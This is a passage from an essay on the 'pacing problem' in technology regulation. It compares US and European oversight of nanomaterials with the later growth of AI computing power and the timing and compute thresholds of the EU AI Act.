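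Kandlikar thought tiers would protect the start-ups that dominated the industry and free regulators to monitor companies instead of doing research they could not afford. He also said in Nanowerk's *Study suggests new regulations needed to govern nanotechnology risks* (2009) that nanomaterials were "unregulated in the United States". This was an overstatement, because the EPA had already issued orders to one maker of carbon nanotubes.

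Tiered testing did not close the gap in Europe. *Towards a more effective and efficient governance and regulation of nanomaterials* (2017) found a "great discrepancy" between how quickly new nanomaterials reached the market and how long it took to assess their risks under REACH. It recommended cheaper laboratory and computer methods, and more research into how nanomaterials cause harm, so that regulators could predict the effects of one material from tests on another.

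The 2009 estimate that testing would cost $1.18 billion could also help opponents of compulsory testing. Legal Planet's *Getting Serious About Toxicity Testing* (2009) reported that the estimate had added to fears that testing would discourage innovation, especially at very small companies. Those companies might well have struggled to pay, but who should pay for the tests was a separate question from whether to require them. The country could have afforded the tests, since $1.18 billion was only about 11% of what the federal government had spent on nanotechnology research since 2001.

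### Davies's plan for a new department

Davies argued that American health and safety agencies had been losing capacity since 1980. Products were changing more often, but the agencies' procedures were no faster and might have slowed as Congress and the White House added requirements. Agencies also needed scientists who understood the new fields, but such scientists were scarce and expensive.

Davies proposed a Department of Environmental and Consumer Protection, formed from EPA, the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the two federal workplace safety agencies, the Geological Survey, and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. It would have had about 43,500 staff and $18 billion a year, according to *Nanolessons for Revamping Government Oversight of Technology*, his article that autumn in *Issues in Science and Technology*. He included the Geological Survey and the National Oceanic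 and Atmospheric Administration because he wanted a science agency that also regulated. He thought good scientists would rather work there than at a regulator with a small research office.

Manufacturers would write a "sustainability plan" for most products, describing what was in the product, its known harms, what happened to it after use, and why it posed no undue risk. The government would then sort products into four groups:

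- Very low risk, such as books and furniture: the manufacturer keeps the plan, or does not need one. Davies put 70% to 90% of products in this group.
- Risks that a warning can deal with, as with some household cleaners: the manufacturer supplies a label or safety sheet.
- Suspected harm after a product goes on sale: the government can stop production or sales while it investigates.
- Some likelihood of harm, as with pesticides: the government reviews the product before sale.

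In the last two groups, the manufacturer would have to show that its data supported a finding of safety. This would have reversed the burden of proof under TSCA and concentrated scarce staff on the products most likely to do damage. Davies also suggested that the department regularly publish the number of products it should have reviewed but could not, which would have directly measured how far oversight was behind.

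The merger itself would have added less capacity than the staff total suggests, because most of those people already worked for the six agencies. A new department also could not have made toxicity tests much quicker. Congress never created the department, and even if it had agreed at once, many of Davies's changes would have come too late for the early 2010s, because he expected them to take a decade or more.

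### Advice on future technology

Davies also complained in Issues in Science and Technology that the institutions for forecasting and assessing technology were "weak or nonexistent". Congress once had such an institution, the Office of Technology Assessment. Created in 1972, it studied the likely effects of new technologies and set out options for lawmakers without recommending one. Congress stopped funding it in 1995, when a new Republican majority was looking for savings. The office cost roughly $20 million a year, a little over 1% of what the government spent on nanotechnology research in 2009.

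GAO began producing some technology assessments in 2002 but did not set up a large dedicated science and technology team until 2019. In between, members of Congress could get advice from the National Research Council and the Congressional Research Service, but they had no office of their own whose main job was to look ahead at technology.

Britain closed the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution in 2011, three years after the commission called for compulsory reporting of nanomaterials. Parliament kept its smaller Office of Science and Technology, which writes short briefings for members. France had created a parliamentary technology office in 1983, and the Netherlands and Germany had also set up bodies to advise their parliaments. Denmark's technology board, known for its panels of ordinary citizens, lost its public funding soon after Britain's commission closed.

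It is hard to show that such offices led to faster oversight. France had one and introduced a compulsory register of nanomaterials, but Britain and Germany also had them and set up no general national register. The offices could warn lawmakers about a technology, but they could not collect data from companies or write rules. The case for keeping them is that they were cheap and few other public bodies had the job of studying a technology before there was anything to regulate.

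### AI after 2012

AI grew much faster than nanotechnology by any comparable measure. In 2012 a program called AlexNet won a leading image-recognition contest. The right answer was missing from its top five guesses about 15% of the time, compared with about 26% for the runner-up. By 2015 the winner's error rate was below 4%.

The computing power used to train the largest systems grew even faster. OpenAI estimated in 2018 that it had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012. The research group Epoch AI later studied a larger set of systems and found a doubling time of about six months. Even at Epoch's slower rate, computing power grows 64-fold in three years and 256-fold in four, while GAO's test for a high clockspeed requires it only to double.

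The US government at first showed few signs of paying attention to AI. The President's science advisers left AI off their list of computing priorities in 2013, and the White House did not set up its AI subcommittee until 2016. On 30 November 2016, a Senate subcommittee held what was apparently the first congressional hearing devoted to AI. This was about four years after AlexNet. At Epoch's rate of fourfold growth a year, the largest training runs would have grown roughly 256-fold in that time.

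Congressional attention to AI then rose quickly. Stanford University's AI Index found more than three times as many mentions of AI in the Congressional Record in 2019 and 2020 as in 2017 and 2018. These counts show when politicians became interested in AI but not when they began to oversee it, because a member who mentions AI may only be asking for more research money.

The delay did little immediate harm, since a program that labelled photographs needed no special regulator. But officials missed an inexpensive chance to learn where the field was going. Researchers often published enough detail about their systems for others to estimate how much computing power they used. A small government office could have tracked these figures from 2012 without any new law, but the best-known early estimate came from a company in 2018.

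### Was speed the real obstacle?

Some delay is useful. A rule on carbon nanotubes written in 2005 might have ignored their length, because scientists did not yet know how much it could matter. Andrew Askland, who wrote the introduction to the book by Marchant and colleagues, considered letting the law wait until research was close to practical use. In the meantime, review boards would protect human subjects and funding agencies would control dangerous materials. He rejected this compromise partly because officials who start late have to learn in a hurry, which can delay good products as well as bad ones. He also feared that a technology would by then be "locked in", or so closely connected to other systems that it would be very hard to change.

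Safety publications increased more than fivefold between 2005 and 2009, so waiting gave regulators more evidence. But waiting for thorough data on every existing material would have taken decades at the testing rate Choi and colleagues thought plausible.

Marchant and colleagues attributed the pacing problem, in which oversight falls behind technology, to both accelerating technology and slow institutions. For nanomaterials, the evidence better supports the explanation of slow institutions. Federal nanotechnology research grew by only about half between 2006 and 2010, and industry had used carbon black, the largest nanomaterial by weight, for decades. A long White House review delayed EPA's reporting rule, and slower science would not have shortened that review.

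Old laws can also cover new technologies, as TSCA did with carbon nanotubes. Lyria Bennett Moses, another contributor to the 2011 book, found that writing a special law for each new technology may leave gaps, cost more to run alongside existing laws, become outdated as the technology changes, and favour narrow groups. She thought lawmakers should decide case by case. Her caution is reasonable, but an old law covers only what its definitions allow, and EPA's reading of TSCA left out nanoscale titanium dioxide.

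Marchant and colleagues suggested several ways to make the law quicker, but most work best where there is little disagreement. An American agency can use "direct final rulemaking" to skip the usual comment period, for instance, but it must withdraw the rule if it receives an adverse comment. That would have been little use for a rule as contested as EPA's. Expiry dates force legislators to look at laws again, but legislators often renew them without much thought. Companies and scientists can write voluntary codes of conduct more quickly, but Brian Rappert found that these codes tended to record what people were already doing.

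Speed is a bigger obstacle for AI. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models during negotiations. The first of the act's delayed duties for high-risk systems begin in December 2027. If the largest training runs doubled every six months from the proposal until then, they would grow about 10,000-fold. Many of the duties concern how people use AI, so they do not become outdated whenever models get larger. But METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has sped up suggests that officials may have even less time to adjust.

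Rules based on computing power are especially likely to become outdated. As passed in 2024, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. If the largest training runs quadruple in size each year, they will be ten times larger than today's largest run in less than two years. A threshold set at today's maximum to cover a few leading developers could then cover many more. The act lets the Commission change the threshold without a new law, but officials still have to notice when it needs changing.
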